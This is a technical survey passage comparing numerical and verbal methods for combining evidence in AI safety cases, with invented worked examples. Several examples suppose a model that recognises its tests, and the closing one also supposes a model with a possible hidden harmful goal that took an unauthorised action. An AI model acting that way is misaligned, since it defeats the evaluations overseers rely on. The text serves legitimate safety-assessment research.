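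An assessor may count an undercutting objection as a separate item, the same mistake already seen with evaluation awareness. Suppose, with the original figures, that a software bug stopped the model from submitting any answers in the exercises. The bug was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so its ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. An assessor who adds it as a fourth item still gets 0.40. She should instead remove the +1.00 for the exercises, because any model would have failed them with the bug. The total is then −0.60, and confidence is 20%. The arithmetic can accommodate the objection, but only if she realises which earlier entry it changes. A Bayesian network would record this dependence with an arrow from the bug to the test result.

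Enough support can outweigh any objection with a ratio above zero. A finding that could not occur if the claim were true has a ratio of zero and brings confidence to zero, whatever else the assessor has found. Real findings rarely have a ratio of zero, since the outside laboratory might have made a mistake. The total also hides conflict, because findings of +3 and −3 leave the odds unchanged. An assessor can avoid this by reporting the positive and negative sums separately.

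The method is sound in principle, but the ratios are hard to obtain. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source of data on how well each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim. Bloomfield and Rushby use the log-ratio only to check whether a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. If it does, the assessor directly estimates the probability of the claim given the evidence and uses that probability in the rest of the calculation.

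### Belief functions

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, lets an assessor leave part of her belief uncommitted. Guiochet and colleagues illustrate it with an indicator light. An observer might assign belief masses of 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and the remaining 0.3 to "on or off", meaning she cannot tell. Her belief that the light is on is 0.2. The plausibility that it is on is 0.5, which is one minus her belief that it is off.

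For a safety claim the three masses are "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown". Suppose a developer's evaluation gives 0.9 to "safe" and 0.1 to "unknown", while an outside laboratory's gives 0.8 to "unsafe" and 0.2 to "unknown". To combine them, the assessor first multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other:

| | Laboratory: unsafe (0.8) | Laboratory: unknown (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: safe (0.9)** | Conflict: 0.72 | Safe: 0.18 |
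| **Developer: unknown (0.1)** | Unsafe: 0.08 | Unknown: 0.02 |

The model cannot be both safe and unsafe, so combining the evidence requires a rule for the 0.72. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other three products by their sum, 0.28, which gives 0.64 safe, 0.29 unsafe and 0.07 unknown. Ronald Yager's rule instead moves the 0.72 to "unknown", so the same evidence that favoured safety under Dempster's rule becomes inconclusive, with 0.18 safe, 0.08 unsafe and 0.74 unknown.

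We can interpret the 0.9 and 0.8 in Dempster's rule as the chances that each source is reliable. The sources contradict each other, so they cannot both be reliable. The rule excludes that possibility and rescales the chances of the remaining ones to sum to 1. This is reasonable if the two chances are well founded and independent. But when 72% of the mass is in conflict, the disagreement itself suggests that somebody overestimated a source's reliability, and the rule still uses the original estimates. The result has less uncertainty (0.07) than either source had alone (0.1 and 0.2).

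Dempster's rule also favours the side with more sources. If the developer adds a second test that also assigns 0.9 to "safe", the combined mass for "safe" rises from 0.64 to 0.95. As with the product of doubts, that increase is appropriate only if the two tests could fail independently.

Yager's rule is more cautious, but its result depends on the order in which the evidence is combined. If the assessor combines the developer's first test with the laboratory's result and then adds the second test, she gets 0.85 safe. If she combines the developer's two tests first and then adds the laboratory's result, she gets 0.20 safe. Combining all three at once avoids this dependence on order and gives 0.20. With that method, further support can never raise "safe" above 0.2, the share that the laboratory left unknown.

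An undercutting objection is easier to represent here than in a sum. The assessor moves mass from "safe" to "unknown" and adds nothing to "unsafe". If the model recognised many of the developer's tests, she might halve the developer's 0.9 to 0.45, and Dempster's rule would then give 0.14 safe, 0.69 unsafe and 0.17 unknown. She still has to choose the size of the reduction, and she can easily put the mass in the wrong place. Graydon and Holloway recorded a faulty proof as 0.9 "insufficient" in a constructed case where engineers had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover. They then noted that 0.9 "uncertain" might have been more appropriate.

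Some schemes leave out evidence against the claim. Guiochet and colleagues start from the same theory but fix disbelief at zero, because they hold that the evidence in a safety case cannot be false. Their scheme can therefore represent weak support but not counterevidence.

### Jøsang's triangle and three safety-case methods

Herd and colleagues use subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed. He drew each opinion as a point in a triangle with belief, disbelief and uncertainty at the corners. Total ignorance is at the uncertainty corner, and strong evidence on both sides is near the middle of the opposite edge, so conflicting evidence is far from ignorance. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, by Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), explains that each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution, whose mean represents belief and whose spread represents uncertainty.

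Reducing an opinion to one number loses this distinction. The usual method multiplies the uncertain part by a base rate and adds the result to the belief. Herd and colleagues define the base rate as the probability of the claim before any belief is committed, and it is often 0.5. Dempster's result above then becomes 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.07, or 68%, and Yager's becomes 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.74, or 55%. The second figure looks like mild confidence, although most of it comes from splitting the uncertain part arbitrarily.

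**Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee** (2013) ask the assessor to rate how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is, and treat the rest as uncertainty. They hope that asking both questions will reduce confirmation bias. They use Dempster's rule to combine independent lines of support, and a weighted average to combine subclaims that cover different parts of a claim. In their example, a fault tree analysis (a study of how component failures could combine) is rated 0.7 sufficient and 0.1 insufficient, and testing is rated 0.5 and 0.2. Dempster's rule combines these into 0.81 sufficient and 0.11 insufficient.

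They give no exact test for accepting an argument, but they reject one because its uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency. A test based on that comparison would miss a serious disagreement. In the developer and laboratory case, Dempster's rule gives 0.64 for sufficiency and 0.07 for uncertainty, which looks acceptable, but the comparison leaves out the 0.29 for "unsafe". Under Yager's rule, the same argument would fail because uncertainty is four times sufficiency.

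**Cyra and Górski** (2011) let assessors use words. The assessor chooses one of four decisions, from "rejectable" (0) through "opposable" (1/3) and "tolerable" (2/3) to "acceptable" (1), and one of six levels of confidence in that decision, from "lack of confidence" (0) to "for sure" (1). Leaving aside a scaling step, the conversion is:

- belief = confidence × decision
- disbelief = confidence × (1 − decision)
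- uncertainty = 1 − confidence

The verdict "with very high confidence opposable" has a confidence of 0.8, so it becomes 0.27 belief, 0.53 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. Cyra and Górski then apply different formulas to different kinds of argument step. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Cyra and Górski use Yager's rule where several arguments separately support the same claim.

Cyra and Górski's scheme is one of only two among the twelve that have been tested empirically. They asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments, then compared the students' conclusions with the scheme's. The typical (root-mean-square) difference was between 0.66 and 1.10 steps on the verbal scale, depending on the kind of argument. When students judged the same argument twice, their own answers differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps, about as much as the scheme's differed from theirs. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging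 but weak evidence. Cyra and Górski used the same data to set the scaling functions and to test them, and students' judgement may not be the right standard for a safety case.

**Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues** (2015) use Jøsang's opinions throughout the argument. To merge opinions A and B about one claim, they apply his consensus operator:

belief = (bA × uB + bB × uA) / (uA + uB − uA × uB)

where b is belief and u is uncertainty. Disbelief has the same formula with d in place of b, and the new uncertainty is uA × uB divided by the same denominator. Each opinion counts in proportion to the other's uncertainty, so the more certain source has more influence.

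In the developer and laboratory case, the consensus operator gives the same masses as Dempster's rule because each source commits belief to only one side. The two rules give different results when sources agree. For Ayoub and colleagues' two ratings of 0.7 and 0.5, Dempster's rule gives 0.81 because it treats agreement as reinforcement. The consensus operator, which averages the opinions and reduces only the uncertainty, gives 0.70.

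Disbelief can shrink quickly when opinions are combined at higher levels of an argument. Duan and colleagues' example is an airport X-ray scanner that must not over-radiate passengers. A fault tree analysis of its timer interlock carries 0.50 disbelief and 0.30 belief. Adding a favourable test with much lower uncertainty reduces disbelief in the interlock to 0.15. They then combine the interlock with the software using a logical "or", which multiplies their disbeliefs (0.15 × 0.22) and leaves about 0.03 disbelief in the top-level claim. This makes sense if either safeguard alone would protect the passenger, but the top-level claim is that engineers have eliminated all causes of over-radiation, which seems to need both.

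Bloomfield and Rushby accept such methods as plausible for judging how well evidence supports a single claim, but they take the many competing combination rules as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

### Graphs of supporting and attacking arguments

In a support-and-attack graph, each argument is a node with a starting strength between 0 and 1, and each arrow means that one argument supports or attacks another. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation, which starts with the arguments that have no supporters or attackers and works through the graph from there. For every other argument, it combines the strengths of the supporters and attackers into one number, then uses that number to raise or lower the argument's starting strength.

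Two common rules differ at both steps. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both rules, where w is the claim's starting strength.

**DF-QuAD** multiplies. It takes one minus each attacker's strength and multiplies these together, does the same for the supporters, and subtracts:

s = product of (1 − attacker) − product of (1 − supporter)

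where a product with nothing in it counts as 1. If s is positive, the final strength is w + (1 − w) × s. If s is negative, it is w + w × s, which is lower than w.

**Quadratic energy** adds:

s = sum of supporters − sum of attackers

It then calculates h = s² / (1 + s²). The final strength is w + (1 − w) × h if s is positive and w − w × h if s is negative.

For example, the claim that a model cannot help non-experts with hacking might have a starting strength of 0.5. Three internal test suites support it with strength 0.5 each, and an outside laboratory's successful attack opposes it with strength 0.9. For DF-QuAD, s is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.025, and the final strength is 0.49, slightly below the starting strength. For quadratic energy, s is 1.5 − 0.9, or 0.6, h is 0.36 / 1.36, or 0.26, and the final strength is 0.63, well above the starting strength.

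The difference comes from how each rule combines several modest supporters. DF-QuAD turns three supporters at 0.5 into 0.875, slightly less than the attacker's 0.9, while quadratic energy adds them to get 1.5. With a fourth suite of the same strength, the DF-QuAD result would also be above the starting point, at 0.52, and quadratic energy would give 0.77.

DF-QuAD limits how far further support can raise the claim. Since the attacker leaves a factor of 0.1, s cannot exceed 0.1, and no number of favourable suites can raise the claim above 0.55. Against an attacker of strength 1, support can at best bring the claim back to its starting strength. Quadratic energy has no such limit, so enough weak favourable tests will bring the claim close to 1 whatever the laboratory found.

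The limit can stop further evidence from changing the result. If one supporter and one attacker both have strength 1, both products are zero, and DF-QuAD leaves the claim at 0.5 however many more attackers the assessor adds. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) calls this problem saturation and presents quadratic energy as a way to avoid it. Cavatorta and Rago (2026) also write in *Argumentation for Common Ground* that a stronger attacker always lowers the result under quadratic energy but may have no effect under DF-QuAD.

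Neither rule distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Both satisfy what Kampik and colleagues call balance, which means that a claim keeps its starting strength if its attackers and supporters are equally strong. A claim with no evidence keeps it too. Cavatorta and Rago choose 0.5 as a neutral starting strength, so a final 0.5 can mean either that nobody has tested the model or that two excellent tests gave opposing results.

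Graphs are better suited to undercutting objections, because an argument can attack another argument instead of the claim. One node for evaluation awareness can attack all three test suites at once, which also records that they share a weakness. If the assessor is certain that the model recognised every internal test, she gives this objection strength 1, and the suites should count for nothing. DF-QuAD reduces each suite to 0, and the claim's score falls from 0.49 to 0.05. Quadratic energy only halves each suite, to 0.25, and the claim's score falls from 0.63 to 0.49. Quadratic energy would have given 0.28 if she had deleted the three suites, so evidence that she knows to be worthless still raises the claim's score.

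Arrows in these graphs can attack only nodes. If the scores are genuine but do not bear on this claim, attacking the scores would also weaken every other claim that relies on them. The assessor can avoid this by adding a node for the inference, such as "failing these exercises means failing real attacks", and attacking that node instead.

It can also be hard to tell which argument produced the result. Naudot and colleagues give a graph where, under quadratic energy, two arguments each lower the claim's score on their own but raise it together. An assessor who listed each argument's effect separately would describe both as evidence against the claim, even though they jointly support it.

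Most published uses of these rules are outside safety, for example in credit decisions, recommendation systems and peace negotiations. The strengths are not probabilities, so a final strength of 0.63 does not mean 63% confidence that the model is safe.

### How the four approaches compare

| Scheme | Separates conflict from ignorance? | Can support cancel an objection? | Can represent an undercutting objection? |
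|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No, both can give 0 | Yes, unless the objection's weight is large | Only if the assessor rescores the evidence |
| Log-likelihood ratios | No, unless she reports both sums | Yes, unless the finding rules the claim out | Yes, by re-estimating earlier ratios |
| Dempster's rule | Yes, but it understates conflict | Yes, unless the opposing source is certain | Yes, by moving belief to "unknown" |
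| Yager's rule | No, it adds conflict to "unknown" | No, if she combines all sources at once | Yes, by moving belief to "unknown" |
| DF-QuAD | No | Only back to the start, or slightly above it | Yes, fully |
| Quadratic energy | No | Yes | Only in part |

Belief functions come closest to keeping conflict visible, but both combination rules lose some of it. In the worked case, the most informative figure is the 0.72 in conflict. Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule adds it to the 0.02 that was actually unknown. An assessor who reports the 0.72 next to the result tells the reader that two confident sources disagree and that somebody should find out why.

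Assessors can also score an objection instead of investigating it. A laboratory's successful attack may show a real ability, or the laboratory may have tested the wrong version of the model, and assessors cannot determine which from any of these formulas. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to resolve objections before calculating anything. If a decision is due before anyone can explain the contradiction, a scheme that counts both sides at least gives the unexplained result some weight, though how much depends on the rule.

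## How do qualitative methods reach a verdict without a score?

Assessors who use a qualitative method treat an outside laboratory's successful attack as an open objection to the safety case, rather than weighing it against the developer's favourable tests. They withhold the verdict until somebody has dealt with the objection. The verdict is a word or a phrase, but the rules for reaching it can be as strict as a formula, and some of them include a formula.

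### The Assurance 2.0 procedure

Under Assurance 2.0, a favourable verdict needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible justification, which means the assessors must be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. They check the logic first, then look for defeaters, and calculate probabilities last, if at all.

To check the logic, an assessor asks whether each step in the argument follows. Developers may use only a few kinds of step, such as making a claim more specific, replacing it with a related claim, splitting it into parts or attaching evidence to it, and they must justify each step in writing. If the subclaims and the side-claim are true, the parent claim must be true, not just more likely. In the cyber-misuse case, the developer therefore needs the side-claim that failure in the exercises means failure in real attacks. A parent claim counts as true only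 if everything beneath it does. Otherwise it is "unsupported" rather than false, because a system may be safe even if one argument for its safety has failed.

The next step is to search for defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) let anyone attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until somebody investigates the doubt, that part and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, are unsupported. A vague suspicion therefore blocks the top-level claim as completely as a proven failure does. Barrett and colleagues add that any probabilities already given to the blocked claims become meaningless, although figures elsewhere in the argument may remain meaningful.

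The team can resolve a defeater in three ways:

- They can refute it, for example by showing that the laboratory attacked an earlier version of the model. The original argument then stands, and the team can keep the refuted defeater as a note for later reviewers.
- They can confirm it and repair the problem, which may mean changing the argument, the claim or the system itself.
- They can accept it as a residual doubt, if they can show that the risk is small enough.

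Under these rules, no number of favourable results can offset an objection (a "defeater") unless those results help to refute it.

Once no active defeaters remain, the assessors may apply the probability rules for combining subclaims, or they may stop. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the assessors finish with a "sentencing statement", in which they judge that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide. They also explain how they explored doubts and what evidence could have disproved the case.

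Few frontier AI cases are likely to pass this procedure easily, because the step from test results to behaviour in use is rarely conclusive. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves suspect that nobody may be able to work out, after the fact, why an AI system should have the properties claimed for it, because it lacks the kind of design that would supply reasons. They propose instead placing the system inside a larger design that relies on it very little.

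### Where counting comes back in

Residual doubts are the exception to the veto, so the rules for accepting them matter a great deal. Assessors judge the risk of each doubt from how likely it is to lead to a failure and how bad the failure would be. Bloomfield and Rushby then use four classes:

| Class | Risk from one doubt | Risk from many together | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Above the threshold | Above the threshold | Eliminate or reduce it |
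| Minor | Below the threshold | Possibly above it | Control the number |
| Manageable | Below the threshold | Below it at the present number and severity | May accept |
| Negligible | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | May accept |

This is why ten minor warnings from a code checker may pass when a hundred would not. Suppose each warning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hiding a serious fault, and the team will tolerate a total chance of 0.5% (both figures are invented). Ten warnings contribute at most 0.1%, and a hundred contribute up to 1%. An assessor who approved the warnings one at a time would never notice the total passing the limit.

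The addition has a mathematical basis. Bloomfield and Rushby derive an upper limit on the probability that a claim C is false:

P(not C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Deductiveness doubts concern cases that the argument leaves out, such as three sensor failures in a system built to survive two. Evidential doubts concern the evidence, and interior doubts concern whether a step that looks valid applies here. If the team has identified all the doubts, the claim can be false only if at least one of them is justified. This is the same sum-of-doubts rule, although the method otherwise avoids scores.

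Assessors seldom have good figures to add up. Because the consequences of a hidden bug are hard to predict, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest collecting statistics on how often human reviewers wrongly dismiss a code checker's warnings. For now, they rely on expert judgement to decide whether risks fall well below the threshold. They also recommend recording small, repeated doubts about evidence separately. If an assessor instead slightly lowers her confidence in each test result, nobody may notice how large the doubts are in total.

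Bloomfield and Rushby hold that some doubts cannot be accepted as residual. If an assessor suspects that the subclaims do not imply the parent claim, the team must investigate and remove the problem. Evaluation awareness seems to be a doubt of this kind, since it is an undercutting objection. By this standard, a developer could not simply list it as a limitation.

The weak point of these methods is how the team classifies objections. Moving an objection from "significant" to "minor" stops it from blocking a favorable verdict, and a team facing a release date has a reason to do so. Readers can check the decision only if the team records its reasons. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers on defeaters and related kinds of documentation and finds that these reasons often remain implicit. It warns that developers could exploit this to game audits and create false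 confidence.

### Eliminative argumentation

In eliminative argumentation, developers start from the ways the system might be unsafe and try to rule out each one. Assurance 2.0 allows this too. Developers attach the exact opposite of the top-level claim, "the system is unsafe", and split it into possible reasons until each is specific enough to refute with evidence. For example, the software might be able to crash with a runtime error, which automatic analysis can sometimes rule out.

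Goodenough and colleagues apply the idea to their program with four blocks of code. They list eight doubts. Four are that each block might contain a glaring error. The other four are that the inference from the test might be invalid, the procedure for judging the test might be wrong, the result might belong to an old version, and the record of which blocks ran might be mistaken. One test removes three of the four doubts about the blocks, and a proof removes the doubt about the inference. Nobody has looked into the remaining four doubts, so confidence is 4/8.

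This count can rise sharply even when the probability hardly changes. If one block in a thousand contains a glaring error, the chance that all four are sound is 99.6% before the test and rises only to 99.9% afterwards. Goodenough and colleagues think the count better reflects what the test achieved. But a plain count treats all eight doubts equally, although some depend on others. If the procedure for judging the test is wrong, the three doubts that the test removed come back.

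The count also depends on how the argument is laid out. The program has two possible paths, so the developers could have listed one doubt per path instead of one per block. The same successful test would then give 1/2 instead of 3/4, even though one part of the program is untested in both cases. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing such fractions between arguments. They also give no credit for further evidence against a doubt that has already been eliminated, so if 15,000 successful tests eliminate it, another 15,000 add nothing.

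If developers cannot eliminate a doubt, they can fix the system or narrow the claim. For a system that sometimes fails in the cold, "works reliably" might become "works reliably above freezing". A failed test below freezing then no longer counts against the claim, though the failure still matters to anyone who uses the system in the cold.

Specialists disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* explains that, on one view, resolving it only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised the doubt, while on another, the work of finding and resolving the doubt deserves some credit. An assessor should probably give more credit for a thorough search than for the number of doubts resolved. If she had allowed for problems that nobody had yet thought of, and a thorough search finds fewer than she expected,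 she has reason to be more confident, but easy objections that the developer raised only to dismiss them give her no such reason.

BlackBerry QNX used this approach for the 2018 certification of its operating system, after years of using Bayesian networks in its safety cases. The company says the approach let reviewers question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and made the safety case more honest. The company adds that this may be unwelcome to anyone trying to get an inadequate product certified.

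### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, presented a method at the ESREL safety conference that gives every claim one of three values. An assessor may call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. It must meet four criteria:

- **Direction:** there is plenty of representative evidence, it points consistently one way, and somebody has looked for counterevidence.
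- **Interpretation:** the meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and somebody has checked for bias and hidden assumptions.
- **Source:** the source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or another party without one has verified the evidence.
- **Method:** the method is a recognised one, correctly applied, or independent experts have approved a new one.

A claim that fails any of these criteria is uncertain, unless the assessor can control it as an assumption. To do that, she needs a reliable way to enforce it, or to detect when it stops being true and respond. An AI developer's tests of its own model would normally fail the source criterion until an outsider had verified them.

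A parent claim that needs several subclaims is true when all of them are true, false when any is false, and uncertain otherwise. Hafver and colleagues add a rule for the justification that connects the subclaims to the parent. The parent takes its value from the subclaims if the justification is true, and is uncertain if the justification is false or uncertain.

For example, suppose the parent claim is that a model cannot help non-experts with hacking. The subclaim is that it scored below the apprentice baseline in a set of exercises, and the justification is that performance in the exercises matches performance in real attacks.

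| Subclaim: it scored below the baseline | Justification: exercises match real attacks | Parent claim: it cannot help non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| False | True | False |
| False | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Suppose independent testers have confirmed the scores, and the assessor starts in the top row. An outside laboratory then shows that the model can combine skills that the exercises test separately. The justification is now uncertain, so she moves to the second row, however many exercises the model failed. This verdict does not imply that the model can help non-experts, because the laboratory has not shown that.

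Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top-level claim is that it does as well as experts who inspect the structure up close. The tool matched experts on the same test photographs, and the knowledge behind that result was strong. But nobody knew whether experts would find more cracks in person than in photographs, so the top-level claim was uncertain. The team can at least see from this what to study next.

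An obvious complaint is that the method treats a slight uncertainty like a large one. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with any uncertainty left in it, so every case should prompt more work. They also show how to turn their rule into a probability:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

where A is the subclaim, B is the justification, and 0.5 stands for complete ignorance. If the assessor is certain of the scores and 90% confident that the exercises match real attacks, this gives 95%. Many readers would approve a system at 95% but not one labelled "uncertain", although the evidence is the same. Hafver and colleagues warn against using the formula, because it suggests more precision than the knowledge can support. On the other hand, their three values give the same verdict whether confidence in the justification is 90% or 10%, and a team with time for only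 one more study would want to know which. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

### Grading by rule in medicine

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system widely used in medicine, gives its verdicts in words and specifies how reviewers reach them. It rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers grade the whole body of evidence on one outcome at a time, such as a drug's effect on deaths from heart attacks. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low.

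Reviewers then raise or lower the grade for stated reasons. They can lower it by one or two levels for each of five problems: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise the grade if the effect is very large or grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. For example, the grade for randomised trials with serious design flaws and seriously inconsistent results would drop two levels, from high to low.

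In GRADE, an unfavourable trial changes the estimate of how well the drug works, and its disagreement with the other trials can lower the certainty of that estimate. GRADE therefore separates what the evidence shows from how far to trust it, which a single score cannot do. Reviewers can also lower the certainty when evidence is indirect, which lets them account for one kind of undercutting objection, that a sound study concerns the wrong patients or the wrong outcome.

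GRADE's verbal ratings still involve some arithmetic. Randomised trials start two levels above observational studies, and a serious inconsistency lowers the grade by as much as a serious risk of bias. GRADE's developers discourage mechanical addition, and reviewers may lower the grade only once for two borderline problems. Readers can see and dispute each change to the grade, which they couldn't do with an unexplained "low". AI safety has no agreed equivalent of the randomised trial, so anyone adapting GRADE would first have to defend the starting grades.

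### The rule behind a verbal verdict

When a recommendation rests on several outcomes, a GRADE panel uses a weakest-link rule. The overall grade is the lowest grade among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. Assurance 2.0 uses a veto, so one open objection suspends the verdict until the team resolves it. Reviewers may also go with the majority of findings, often without saying so.

Suppose an assessor rates three findings "low risk", one "moderate" and one "high". The majority verdict is low and the weakest-link verdict is high. Under a veto, there is no verdict until the "high" finding has been investigated, and the verdict then depends on the result.

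Each rule weights the findings. A majority rule weights them all equally, so a developer can improve the verdict by adding easy tests. A weakest-link rule gives all the weight to the worst finding, so a developer who looks harder for problems will tend to get a worse verdict than one who runs only a few tests.

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets assessors write such rules in a small programming language. Assessors describe their confidence in words, and each word covers a range with blurred edges. "High", for instance, might fully cover 0.6 to 0.8 and partly cover values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. They can then write rules such as "if either premise is low, the parent is low". The language also has a built-in rule that converts the words into whole numbers from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain" and averages them. Three premises at "very high" (5) and one at "very low" (1) average 4, which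 is "high", whereas a weakest-link rule would give "very low". A reader who sees only "high" can't tell that it came from an average.

An assessor who states no rule for combining evidence still uses one. If she writes "on balance, the risk is very low", as some AI developers do in their risk reports, she has given the outside laboratory's attack a weight, possibly zero. Her colleagues can estimate that weight by asking what she would have written without the attack, and what she would have written after two more like it. If the verdict is the same each time, the attack played no part in it.

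### How readers understand probability words

Readers can also misread a verbal verdict, because they attach different probabilities to the same words. In 1961, US military chiefs reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and gave it a "fair chance" of success. By the usual account, the planners meant odds of about three to one against, while President Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who observed that these different readings contributed to the landing's failure.

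Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had run into the same problem ten years earlier. In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed giving such words fixed ranges. "Probable", for example, would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points.

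The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a scale of this kind. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested whether people reading sentences from IPCC reports understood these phrases as the scale defines them. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50%, interpreting "very likely" as well under 90% and "very unlikely" as well over 10%. Letting them consult the table of definitions helped little. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase in each sentence worked better, and a follow-up study in 24 countries, published in 2014, found the same.

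A developer that calls a risk "very low" should therefore print the range next to the phrase each time, since a definition in an appendix is unlikely to be enough. It would also need a finer scale than the IPCC's, whose lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%. That is ten times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example threshold for catastrophe. Even then, printing the range only clarifies what the developer believes, and gives readers no further reason to think the belief is correct.

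### What practitioners prefer

The 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* had worked in assurance for 16 years on average, in industries such as cars, aviation, defence and rail. All had used peer review, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a numerical method to a real system.

They distrusted numbers for several reasons. Some doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable inputs, or that the formulas worked. One imagined telling a regulator that he was 86% confident that a system would not hurt anyone, and then having to defend the mathematics. Another expected two assessors to produce quite different figures, with no way to choose between them. Several thought a baseless number was worse than no number, because engineers are used to trusting numbers and might stop asking questions. Numerical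 methods can also take considerable work. One belief-function method needs at least three inputs for each node in the argument, so an industrial case with 500 nodes would need at least 1,500 inputs.

These interviews are better evidence of what practitioners like than of which methods work. The interviewers recruited people from their own professional networks, and at least 11 of the 13 who disliked numerical methods had never used one on a real system.

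The practitioners had complaints about qualitative methods too. Nobody could say when to stop looking for defeaters, whereas some other safety analyses have criteria for completeness. Some noted that almost any claim can be reworded as a defeater, so a team could fill its case with "resolved" objections and make it look more thorough than it is. One thought the profession trusted peer review too much. But some practitioners had clearly found problems by looking for defeaters. One practitioner's organisation had written safety cases for several releases of a product before it tried systematic doubting and found about 25 new problems, about 12 of which were hard to fix.

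### The general case for numbers and for words

The best argument for numbers is that safety decisions come in degrees. Aviation standards, for example, require less evidence for less critical software. Bloomfield and Rushby require sound logic for every system, but use numerical confidence to help decide where developers can safely do less. A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" cannot show how much confidence is lost when a developer drops a test. With numbers, assessors can also vary an input and see whether the conclusion changes, as in the incident-response example.

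People who favor verbal verdicts reply that numbers can displace better information. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had serious concerns about rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. Verbal judgments can also cause harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, a vague phrase concealed odds that might have stopped it. Neither case shows that numbers or words are safer in general.

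Hafver and colleagues object that a number does not show how strong the knowledge behind it was, and that this information is lost as the numbers move up the argument. Subjective logic partly addresses this by recording uncertainty as a separate number, but assessors then have to justify that number too. A plain sentence such as "two experts guessed this and nobody has tested it" may be more useful to the decision-maker.

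Another argument for words is that they keep objections visible, but that depends on whether the developer publishes the objections and its reasons for dismissing them. A strict veto does keep an objection visible, at least until the team resolves it. But a verdict of "on balance, very low risk" can hide an objection as thoroughly as an average can, and a numerical assessment can list every objection next to its score.

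Numbers also make assessors more accountable. If an assessor gives 95% confidence to many claims, others can check later whether about 95% of them held. To check "very low risk" in the same way, they would first have to agree on what the phrase meant. The advantage is smaller for catastrophic risks, since there will be few outcomes to compare with the forecasts, but assessors can still check their forecasts on narrower claims, such as whether an outside tester will get past a safeguard within a month.

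A safety case can use both a number and a verbal verdict by putting the number in the claim. Hafver and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach. For example, the developer claims that the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000 a year, and the assessors give a verbal verdict on whether the argument for that claim survives every objection. A doubt about the data or the model behind the figure then becomes a defeater that can block the claim, whereas an averaging scheme would only lower the score slightly.

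## Does the verdict change when only the combination rule changes?

The same findings can lead to a favourable verdict, an unfavourable one or none at all, depending on the combination rule. Worked examples show that a verdict can reverse in this way, and a study of medical trials found a reversal in real data. Researchers need questions with known answers to learn which rule is more accurate, and AI safety has few of them.

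### Six findings about one model

Suppose the claim is that a model has no hidden harmful goal. Assessors have six findings, and they give each one a score from −2 to 2 and a likelihood ratio. (The whole example is invented.)

| Finding | Score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A behavioural audit finds no misconduct in staged scenarios | +2 | 4 |
| Probes of the model's internal activations find no sign of deception | +1 | 2 |
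| Its written reasoning during the tests reveals no hidden plan | +1 | 1.5 |
| Weeks of deployment pass without a major incident | +1 | 2 |
| The model shows signs of recognising tests | −1 | 1/2 |
| The model once took an action that nobody had authorised | −2 | 1/3 |

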